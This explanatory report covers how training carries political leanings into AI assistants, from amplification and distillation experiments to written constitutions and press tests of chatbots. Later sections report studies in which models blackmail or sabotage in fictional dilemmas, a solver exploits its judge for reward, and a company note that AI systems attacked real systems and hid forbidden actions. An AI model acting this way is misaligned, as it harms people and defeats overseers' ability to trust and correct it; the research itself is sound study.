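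For example, Llama was trained by imitation on data in which 60% of the answers were the Democrats'. On the 100 party questions covered in training, it then gave the Democrats' answer about 72 times and the Republicans' about 28 times. Its agreement score was 0.72, so amplification was 12 points (0.72 − 0.60). When 40% of the training answers were the Democrats', its agreement score was 0.26, so amplification was 14 points (0.40 − 0.26).

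The table averages amplification, in points, over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixes from 10% to 90%. The highest possible average is 25 points, because a model trained on a 90% mix, for example, can exceed that share by only 10 points.

| Training | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Imitation, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
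| Imitation, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Imitation, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |
| Imitation, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |

On the covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and training method amplified the lean. Training that ended with GRPO amplified it least. Liu and colleagues suggest that when all eight answers give the same option, they earn similar rewards, so GRPO provides little training signal. An earlier DPO stage makes this more likely because it leaves the model assigning very high probability to its answers.

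The model picked up some of the data's political lean, despite the negative figures for the other questions. As the Democratic share of the data rose from 30% to 70%, the model gave more Democratic answers to questions it had not been trained on. But the shift was smaller than the change in the data, and it levelled off outside that range.

Some of the amplification comes from how the score counts answers. If 60% of the examples for a question give the Democrats' answer, a model that learns this exactly will give that answer a 60% probability. The score uses only the most probable answer, so it would count the model as Democratic on that question. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank for all five training methods, most of all for imitation alone, but did not disappear. It also persisted when they trained every weight in the model, started from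 instruction-tuned models, or added five times as many ordinary exam questions as opinion questions.

A more serious doubt is whether the models learned opinions at all. They answered each question by giving the number of an option. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the trend mostly reversed too, so more Democratic training data now produced fewer Democratic answers. A model that had learned an opinion would have chosen the same answer under its new number, so much of what these models learned was apparently which number to give. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training exaggerates uneven patterns in the data, but weaker evidence that it exaggerates political views.

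The data also contained conflicting answers to the same question. If a simulated annotator always answered a question the same way, there would be no conflict on that question to amplify. Such amplification seems more likely when a developer pools several annotators or when a single annotator answers inconsistently.

Reasoning before answering removed most of the amplification. In this test, GPT-5.4 wrote a short argument for each answer in the imitation and DPO data, and the trained models wrote their own argument before choosing. The models still learned the lean, but at about its original size, so training on data with 60% Democratic answers produced models that gave roughly 60% Democratic answers.

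### Undoing a lean

Liu and colleagues tested whether further training on balanced data can correct an assistant's political lean. They used 11 versions of Llama whose answers to the covered questions ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of imitation, on data with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers, brought each version to an even split.

DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, as the training formula predicts, because evenly split labels leave the starting odds unchanged. The entirely Republican version needed about 70% Democratic labels to reach the middle. GRPO could not move that version to the middle even when every target answer was the Democrats'. If a model never writes the answer that training would reward, all eight of its answers get zero reward, which gives no signal for changing the model. When the two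 methods were used one after the other, in either order, several of the 11 versions never reached an even split under any mix of labels.

When later training had reversed a model's political lean, the new lean was also fragile. For models that had moved from Republican to Democratic in a second training stage, the researchers halved the weight changes from that stage. This flipped 59% of the answers that had matched the Democrats. The same step flipped almost no answers in models that had been Republican throughout. Two assistants that give the same survey answers can therefore respond very differently to a little more training.

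### Ordinary labels from an opinionated teacher

Most training data contains no survey questions, so the researchers also tested whether training on ordinary tasks could pass on a lean. They used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the answers of another, the teacher.

1. For each pair of groups and each training method, they chose two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with opposite leans as teachers.
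2. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three collections. WinoGrande asks which of two nouns fits a sentence, MMLU contains four-option exam questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems with written solutions.
3. Three smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 2 1B, learned to imitate the answers. A separate copy of each model learned from each teacher and each collection.
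4. The researchers gave the students the opinion questions and subtracted the agreement score of the student with the second teacher from that of the student with the first.

If no lean had travelled, the difference would be about zero. The average differences, in points, were:

| | Questions covered in the teachers' training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |
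| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The average was positive for every collection, including the mathematics problems, and for every training method, pair of groups and student. But on the covered questions, the students picked up only 2% to 9% of the difference between their teachers.

Comparing two students with opposite teachers strengthens the design, because training on almost anything can disturb a model's political answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. Both copies moved away from the original model's answers on subjects such as gay marriage and immigration enforcement. But they moved in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction, and some of the change may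 have been incoherence. Comparing only one copy with the original could have suggested that the copy had absorbed a region's politics.

It is less clear that the students in the distillation test absorbed values. On a WinoGrande question, one teacher might choose "1" up to 65 percentage points more often than the opposing teacher. Transfer was strongest for religion, and on 67% of the covered religion questions the evangelicals' answer had a higher number than the other group's. A student that picked up only a habit of choosing higher numbers would therefore seem to have moved towards evangelical views. Liu and colleagues point out that transfer also occurred on MMLU, where the options have letters, and on the written mathematics solutions. This rules out simply copying option numbers from the training answers, but a student could still have acquired a more general habit that affects which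 number it picks. Giving the students the opinion questions with the options reversed would help to distinguish such a habit from absorbed values.

The teachers were also poor at the tasks. They got 54% of WinoGrande questions right, barely better than guessing, and 41% of the mathematics problems. Qwen3 1.7B's mathematics score fell from 69% to 30% after it learned from them. Mistakes leave more room for a teacher's habits to show, because two correct answers to the same problem can differ only in wording. A competent teacher might therefore pass on less of its lean, so the percentages above may not apply to the models that developers use for labelling.

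### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a similar effect, called subliminal learning, with data that seemed meaningless. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else and train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, although no animal appeared in its training data.

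The effect can be large, but it is unreliable. In one version with wolves, the share of a Qwen student's replies that mentioned the animal rose from 9% to 50%. Most of the effect usually vanished when the student's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) differed between training and testing. The effect did not appear in Llama 3.1, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA.

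Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student shared a starting model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images. In that study, numerical labels for an unrelated task passed on part of a teacher's visual preference to a student that had also started from the same model as the teacher.

A judge model can pass on a trait to a student model without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a student wrote lists of numbers, and preference labels from a judge told to love an animal shifted the student towards that animal. The labels depended on how much more probable each list became for the judge under that instruction. The researchers ran only preliminary tests of judges that give their verdicts in words. In *Subliminal Reinforcement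 Learning* (2026), Kim and Choi used a judge's scores as the reward in GRPO and found transfer in 17 of 48 settings, but the shifts were so small that they seldom changed the animal a student named. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

The distillation results of Liu and colleagues differ on this point, since their Llama teachers influenced Qwen and OLMo students, and the OLMo student moved more than the Llama one. One explanation is that the two experiments involve different signals. A list of random-looking numbers may carry a trait only through quirks shared by models with the same starting weights, while answers to real questions contain habits that any student can copy, such as favouring one option or making a certain kind of mistake. Subliminal learning is also sometimes strong but often absent, whereas the distillation effect is weak but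 more widespread. Both experiments used LoRA to train the students, so the distillation test needs repeating with all the weights trained.

Subliminal learning would matter most when a company trains a new model on labels from an older version of the same model, and using a labeller from another model family would mostly prevent it. If leanings also pass to the new model through the labeller's visible habits, switching families will not be enough.

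### Testing with a relative of the labeller

A developer who suspects that an assistant picked up a bias in training would normally test the finished assistant, but the test may have the same bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language models acting as judges favour models trained on data written by a relative of the judge. The judge and the data-writing model counted as related if they were the same model, if one descended from the other, or if they belonged to the same family. The bias was stronger when the two were more closely related and when a larger share of the training data was machine-written.

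Self-preference thus extends from a judge's own answers to those of models that have learned to write like it. Suppose two student models are equally good, but one learned from a GPT model and the other from a Gemini model. A GPT judge might prefer the first student in 55% of comparisons, and a Gemini judge might prefer the second just as often. A developer who used GPT both to produce the training data and to judge the results would see the first student score five points above an even split, and could easily mistake that for higher quality. Consulting both judges would reveal the disagreement.

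Extra test questions would not correct the error, for the same reason that extra labels do not correct an annotator's bias. The developer needs an unrelated judge model or human judges.

### AI feedback against human feedback

In human evaluations, models trained on AI feedback have often done as well as models trained on human feedback. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google researchers used a large version of the company's PaLM 2 model to label pairs of answers, then trained a much smaller version on those labels. They trained another copy of the smaller model on human labels for the same tasks. Human evaluators then compared the two trained models with each other and with the starting model.

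| | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

Evaluators preferred the model trained on AI feedback over the one trained on human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither reliably different from an even split. AI feedback did worse in AlpacaFarm, where human labels produced the stronger model. Because the tasks and models differ, the two studies don't show which kind of label is better in general, but they are good evidence that AI labels have some use in training.

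Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from bringing in a better model. Many open models of the time were first trained to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. The second stage raised win rates by more than ten points for most base models. But when the researchers trained the base models to imitate GPT-4's answers, with no preference labels, the results matched or beat those of the two-stage method.

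That explanation doesn't cover all the evidence. The Google team also tried using the small model they were training as the labeler, so no stronger model was involved. Evaluators still preferred the trained model's helpful answers to the original's 66% of the time. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model to give feedback and judge the final results, to keep the standard constant. In the main comparison, GPT-4 therefore judged student models that had learned to write like GPT-4, and preference leakage could have inflated their scores.

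Both studies measured the quality of the models' outputs. An evaluator who reads two summaries of a Reddit post is unlikely to learn whether either model now favours higher taxes, and few of the test prompts would have revealed such a difference. An assistant trained on a language model's labels could therefore match one trained on human labels in every row of the table above and still have absorbed its labeller's opinions.

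### Panels of judges

A developer can average the scores of several judges instead of relying on one. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Judging the Judges* while training Qwen3 4B to answer medical and scientific questions, with judges scoring each answer against a written rubric. When a single judge was used, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending only on the judge. The untrained model scored 0.257.

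Averaging two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, did not help, because the resulting score of 0.307 fell between the scores each produced alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which they disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. The best panel reached 0.364 by also giving more weight to whichever judge was more confident in its score. That panel included GPT-4o mini, which also graded the medical test, so some of the panel's lead may come from preference leakage. On a science test with known answers, the best panel's lead over the best single judge was much smaller (41.2% against 40.6%).

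Panels can cancel biases that differ between judges. If one judge adds 0.4 to the score of every left-leaning answer and another subtracts 0.2, their average adds only 0.1. But if both add 0.4, so does the average, and the bias causes no disagreement that would get the answer excluded. Four judges in this study shared a bias towards length, and training with any of them made answers much longer. With the open model gpt-oss-120b as judge, 97% of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. A panel drawn from those four would probably have rewarded length too. An explicit length penalty fixed the problem for GPT-4o mini, but only because the researchers knew what to penalise.

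### Debate before a weaker judge

Another approach is to show the judge an opponent's criticism. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model solves a mathematics problem, a second copy of the model argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the effects of training.

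Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Debate with a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse after its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Preventing the collapse is more useful than raising the peak, because a developer without true answers could not tell when to stop training.

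Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the criticism to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic exploited the judge's bias toward length by writing longer and longer objections, and it won almost every time.

On a political question, a critic could also exploit the judge's political bias. If the judge leaned left, the critic could win by attacking right-leaning answers, and the solver would learn to avoid them. In the mathematics experiment, checking against the true answers would have revealed this kind of failure, but developers have no such answers for contested questions.

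## Trials of written principles and public input

Developers can write a rule for contested questions and tell the judge to apply it. Supporters prefer this to imitating unidentified people. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a clear set of principles, many of them drawn from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, lets developers and the public understand and debate the values going into a model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise presents the company's rules as a public reference that people can criticise and help improve. Written rules are also easier to change, because a model can relabel the data after each revision.

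### The two stages of Constitutional AI

In the first stage of Constitutional AI, a model learns from corrected versions of its own answers.

1. The researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.
2. They pick a principle at random and ask the model to criticise its answer in light of it.
3. The model rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat with other principles.
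4. The researchers train a base model to imitate the final versions, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

In one case, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. The model then criticised its own answer for invading the neighbour's privacy and rewrote it to advise against doing so. Bai and colleagues also wanted an assistant to explain why it objected to a request instead of replying evasively.

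The second stage produces preference labels.

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. A language model reads both answers and a randomly chosen principle, worded as an instruction to choose the response that is, for example, less harmful. Its probabilities for the two options become the label.
3. The researchers combine these labels with human labels for helpfulness and train a reward model on them.
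4. Reinforcement learning then raises the assistant's score.

When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 60% implies a score gap of 0.41, and a label of 99% implies a gap of 4.6. The limit therefore greatly affects how strongly the reward favours the better answer, but no principle in the constitution determines it.

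### How developers use their texts in 2026

Anthropic's constitution has grown far beyond the original list of about ten principles, and the company now uses it for more than criticising, rewriting and comparing answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model first on machine-written documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave as it recommends. The model then learns to imitate example answers that fit the constitution, and finally goes through reinforcement learning on a varied set of tasks. Kutasov and colleagues list making the rewards consistent with the constitution as a problem still to solve.

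OpenAI calls the Model Spec a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. *How we measure alignment* lists failure to follow the Spec's principles among the problems OpenAI tests for. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec better than in May 2024. It attributed most of the improvement to better training, though changes to the rules may have contributed. In any such test, a person or a model has to decide whether an answer follows the Spec.

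### Differences in interpretation

The main objection to written principles is that a model's own leanings can return wherever a principle is vague or conflicts with another.

Constitutional AI chooses principles at random, and two models that apply the same constitution can produce different average labels. Suppose honesty favours answer A and kindness favours answer B. The labelling model puts 90% on A when given the honesty principle and 30% on A when given the kindness principle. If both principles come up equally often, the average label for A is 60%. Another model might apply the kindness principle more strictly and put only 10% on A, which would make the average 50%. The first model's average would also fall to 50% if the constitution included the kindness principle twice and the honesty principle once.

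More specific principles leave less room for interpretation. *C3AI* (2025) cites a finding by Kundu and colleagues that a few general principles about the good of humanity made assistants relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control. But specific principles lengthen the list, and Liao and colleagues found that judges applied a rule more leniently when it was listed with many others.

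There is little evidence on how much judges diverge when they apply the same text. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) were each given Anthropic's full constitution and ranked answers by how well the answers fitted it. The researchers then estimated how much various behaviours affected the rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but sycophancy counted in an answer's favour with Gemma, made almost no difference with Qwen and counted against the answer with GPT-OSS.

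This suggests that the models applied the constitution differently, but the experiment was not designed to test that. Each model ranked a partly different set of answers and did its own scoring for sycophancy, so differences in the answers or the scoring could also explain the result. A better test would have many judges rank the same answers under the same text. OpenAI recommends this kind of research, including on whether some models interpret the Spec in ways that favour particular perspectives.

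Despite this objection, a written text still gives critics a standard where it is clear. Anyone who reads the constitution can see that Gemma is wrong to reward sycophancy. If Gemma had been imitating a crowd, its preference for sycophancy might have accurately reflected the crowd's. The text is much less useful as a standard on questions where its only guidance is to be balanced or use good judgment.

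### A constitution written by the public

If a model labels data according to written principles, it matters who writes them. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative in age, gender, income and geography, to propose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to begin with, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive content and irrelevant proposals, the researchers had 275 statements left.

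The votes divided participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by a consensus score:

$$\text{consensus} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group agree with a statement. About 76% of all participants support it, but its consensus score is only 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement could pass only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it. The researchers chose this cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the version of Anthropic's constitution they compared it with.

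*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly addresses this, because it lets the smaller opinion group block a statement. But it protects only groups that are large and distinctive enough to appear as separate opinion groups in the votes. If 5% of each group opposed a statement and everyone else supported it, the statement would score 0.90 and pass easily.

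About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, with the same data, settings and random seeds. Human raters also compared the models in conversation. Their choices were used to calculate Elo ratings, which were first used in chess. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other.

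| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The harmlessness gap is only just statistically significant and means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", but its discussion treats a higher score as better.) The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the improvement on disability was comparatively large. That fits the principles on accessibility, though the researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

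The models also answered OpinionQA's poll questions. The one trained on the public's principles resembled American opinion slightly less, by two to three points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had voted for an impartial assistant, which need not share their views. A developer who judged the project by similarity to public opinion would have counted the lower resemblance as a failure.

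The same model was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused. Both habits are reasonable ways to follow a principle that requires objectivity. But the principle does not list which disputes evidence can settle, so the model had to judge that itself.

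### OpenAI's survey and the people in the samples

OpenAI's collective alignment study compared the judgments of roughly 1,000 people with its existing Model Spec, which the participants did not read. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings often matched the participants' on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The overall agreement rate was about 80%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other.

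OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a researcher read the participants' responses and suggested new wording, and a reasoning model checked whether the participants' explanations supported it. In the second, a reasoning model proposed the changes, and OpenAI kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed subtler points, for example that participants would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method could handle far more data. However, the automated method tests new wording on one ranking model, so a sentence that corrects that model's interpretation might affect another model differently.

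OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others on principle or because they were not feasible. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included guidelines on political content. During its internal review, OpenAI also considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether permissive rules could allow large-scale political manipulation. It was less likely to change the rules with the most authority, and it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

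Neither sample represents everyone an assistant might affect. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because such participants had given poor data in a pilot. This made the statements more usable but left out people who may encounter AI only through decisions others make with it. The researchers also could not balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools.

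OpenAI's participants lived in 19 countries, but about a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. The other countries averaged about 37 participants each. Even with a random sample of that size, the standard error for a national percentage would be about eight points, and fewer people would have judged any one prompt. The study can therefore identify views common across its participants, but not what Kenyans or Chileans think of a particular answer.

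### Rewards built from explicit criteria

A constitution can set both helpfulness and harmlessness as goals for a model without specifying how much each should count. Gaebler and colleagues tried to make these priorities visible and adjustable. They had Claude Opus 4.7 divide Anthropic's constitution into a rubric of 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. They used the 89 that varied enough to matter in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust directly.

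The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its scores on the criteria:

$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_{89} s_{89}$$

To find the initial weights, each model scored a set of answers on every criterion and then ranked them by how well they fitted the constitution. The researchers chose the weights that made these rankings most probable under an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. In this extension, the chance of ranking an answer first is proportional to e^r. They then removed the top answer, applied the same formula to the rest, and repeated this down the ranking.

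In a simplified example, answer A scores 3 for accuracy and 0 for sycophancy, while answer B scores 2 and 3. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and the fitted weight for sycophancy is 0.5, their rewards are 3 and 3.5, so the formula ranks B first 62% of the time. A developer can forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviour. If that lowers the sycophancy weight to 0 and the accuracy weight stays at 1, the formula ranks A first 73% of the time. A sycophancy weight of −0.5 raises this to 92%.

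Gaebler and colleagues tried both remedies. The constraint stops biased rankings from making the reward favour sycophancy, but it does not guarantee that the reward penalises it. They therefore also added penalties of increasing strength, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and trained the models to imitate those answers. To test the models, they asked them to rate the same text after the user claimed to like or dislike it. Stronger penalties greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the difference also shrank for arguments. Versions with the constraint gave similar results.

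Because praise can be deserved, the grader checked for sycophancy by comparing the model's answer with its answer to the same request without the user's opinion. If the assessment changed, the opinion had probably influenced it. The researchers also penalised models for disagreeing just to seem independent.

Leaving something out of a rubric can help or harm. In a test of job recommendations, Gaebler and colleagues changed preference labels to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models trained with them, while the rubric-based rewards changed little. The rubric measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but not whom the difference favoured, so it had no direct way to reward stereotypes. The comparison somewhat overstates the rubric's advantage, because the altered labels made up only about a quarter of the rankings used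 to fit its weights, whereas the ordinary reward models were further trained only on job recommendations.

The harm comes from undesirable behaviour that the rubric does not cover. Developers cannot adjust the weight given to such behaviour, and training may encourage it if it happens to raise the model's score. Some behaviours are hard to include. The researchers left out deliberate underperformance, for example, because a single answer does not show how well the model could have done. They also selected from fixed sets of answers, which gave the models less opportunity to exploit the rubric than full reinforcement learning would.

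Someone still has to decide whose priorities the explicit weights should reflect. The researchers moved the models across a political range about as wide as that of existing assistants by raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones, or the reverse. They did not change the constitution, so someone who read only the published text would have missed the shift. A developer who wants the public to be able to check a model's values would have to publish these weights too.

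### Whether taught values carry over

No text or set of labels can cover every situation, so a model has to apply what it has learned to new ones. Kutasov and colleagues tested how well models do this with fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each misbehaved.

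| Additional training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the bad action | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice data worked best even though it looked least like the test. In those conversations a person had to decide what to do, and the model only gave advice. A set of similar dilemmas also brought the rate down to about 1%, but it took 28 times as much text and did less to reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit.

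To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, nearly as high as with no additional training. This is good evidence that the rewriting mattered, but the comparison removed both the second draft and the constitution that guided it. Training on answers rewritten without the constitution would show how much the constitution contributed.

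In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, so they had not fully adopted the character in the text.

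Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reporting that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues show only that some training carries over to some distant situations, and they warn that their tests cover a limited set of failures.

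Their dilemmas also have answers that few people would dispute. A model that learns from a constitution not to blackmail anyone may still show a political lean where the constitution calls for balance. Gaebler and colleagues found that political changes carried over to topics absent from training, including abortion and gun control. However, those changes came from weights that the researchers had set by hand, so they don't show that a written request for balance can prevent a political lean.

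## What tests of deployed assistants can show

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules that call for balance on contested political questions. Since 2025, journalists, academics and the two companies have asked assistants such questions to check whether their answers are balanced. The results differ more than one would expect from tests of the same few models.

### One-sided answers in 30 words

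In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models about American political disputes, such as affirmative action and birthright citizenship. 문 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (*AI 정치성향, 챗GPT ‘좌편향’…제미나이만 ‘중립’*) that the Post switched off personalisation and asked each question five times. The Post asked for answers of at most 30 words that a ninth-grader could follow. Journalists then judged whether the answers presented left-leaning views, right-leaning views or a mixture, according to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026).

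| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

(For GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Grok, the last column is what remains after subtracting the first two.) The sixth model was Arya, from the social network Gab. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* says Arya is positioned as conservative, but the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that half of Arya's answers leaned left.

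Press reports disagree on the number of questions, but the percentages are consistent with 30. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once, and one in 30 is 3%. Claude and Grok therefore differ by a single question in the first column. They differ much more in the second, because all of Claude's one-sided answers leaned left, while Grok's were split 12 to 10.

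The word limit probably made the answers more one-sided. Thirty words leave room for about one argument on each side, so a model that would normally present the other side in its third paragraph counts as one-sided here. But the limit cannot explain why 24 of GPT-5.5's 25 one-sided answers leaned left, and Gemini covered both sides 28 times under the same limit. The test shows which argument a model gives when space is short. Finding out how much of the lean remains in ordinary answers would require asking the same questions without the limit.

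Grok's political leaning is the least settled. In May 2026, Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

### Slant as Americans perceive it

The Post based its test on a 2025 study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans judge the answers in head-to-head comparisons, without seeing the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

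People saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) gives the results by company. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, and xAI's models had the second-largest perceived slant. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average indistinguishable from neutral. One answer that people saw as left-leaning, from an Alibaba model, supported abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

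Democrats saw a left slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, though a milder one than Republicans saw. Disagreement with the answers therefore can't be the whole reason people call them biased, because Democrats would then have found left-leaning answers neutral. In a later run, on models released by late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models. Grok ranked furthest left in that run, as Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*.

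Perceived slant is different from error. The researchers chose questions about values, which have no single correct answer, and Hall accepts that the measure works less well on matters of fact. An answer can also take no side and still be one that nobody should want. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide.

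DeepSeek looked neutral to the public in 2025 and gave left-leaning answers to 70% of the Post's questions a year later. The company had released a new model in the meantime, but the raters and the scoring had changed too, so the two results do not show that DeepSeek moved left.

When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people saw less slant, particularly Republicans, and rated the answers as better. A few words in the prompt can therefore change an assistant's apparent politics without retraining.

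### The developers' own measurements

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative question describes the country as being invaded and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

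GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without good reason

The highest scores OpenAI reports for its older models are 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and it reports scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. But a model that always leaned left could get the same score as one that always leaned right, so OpenAI's figures neither confirm nor contradict the Post's.

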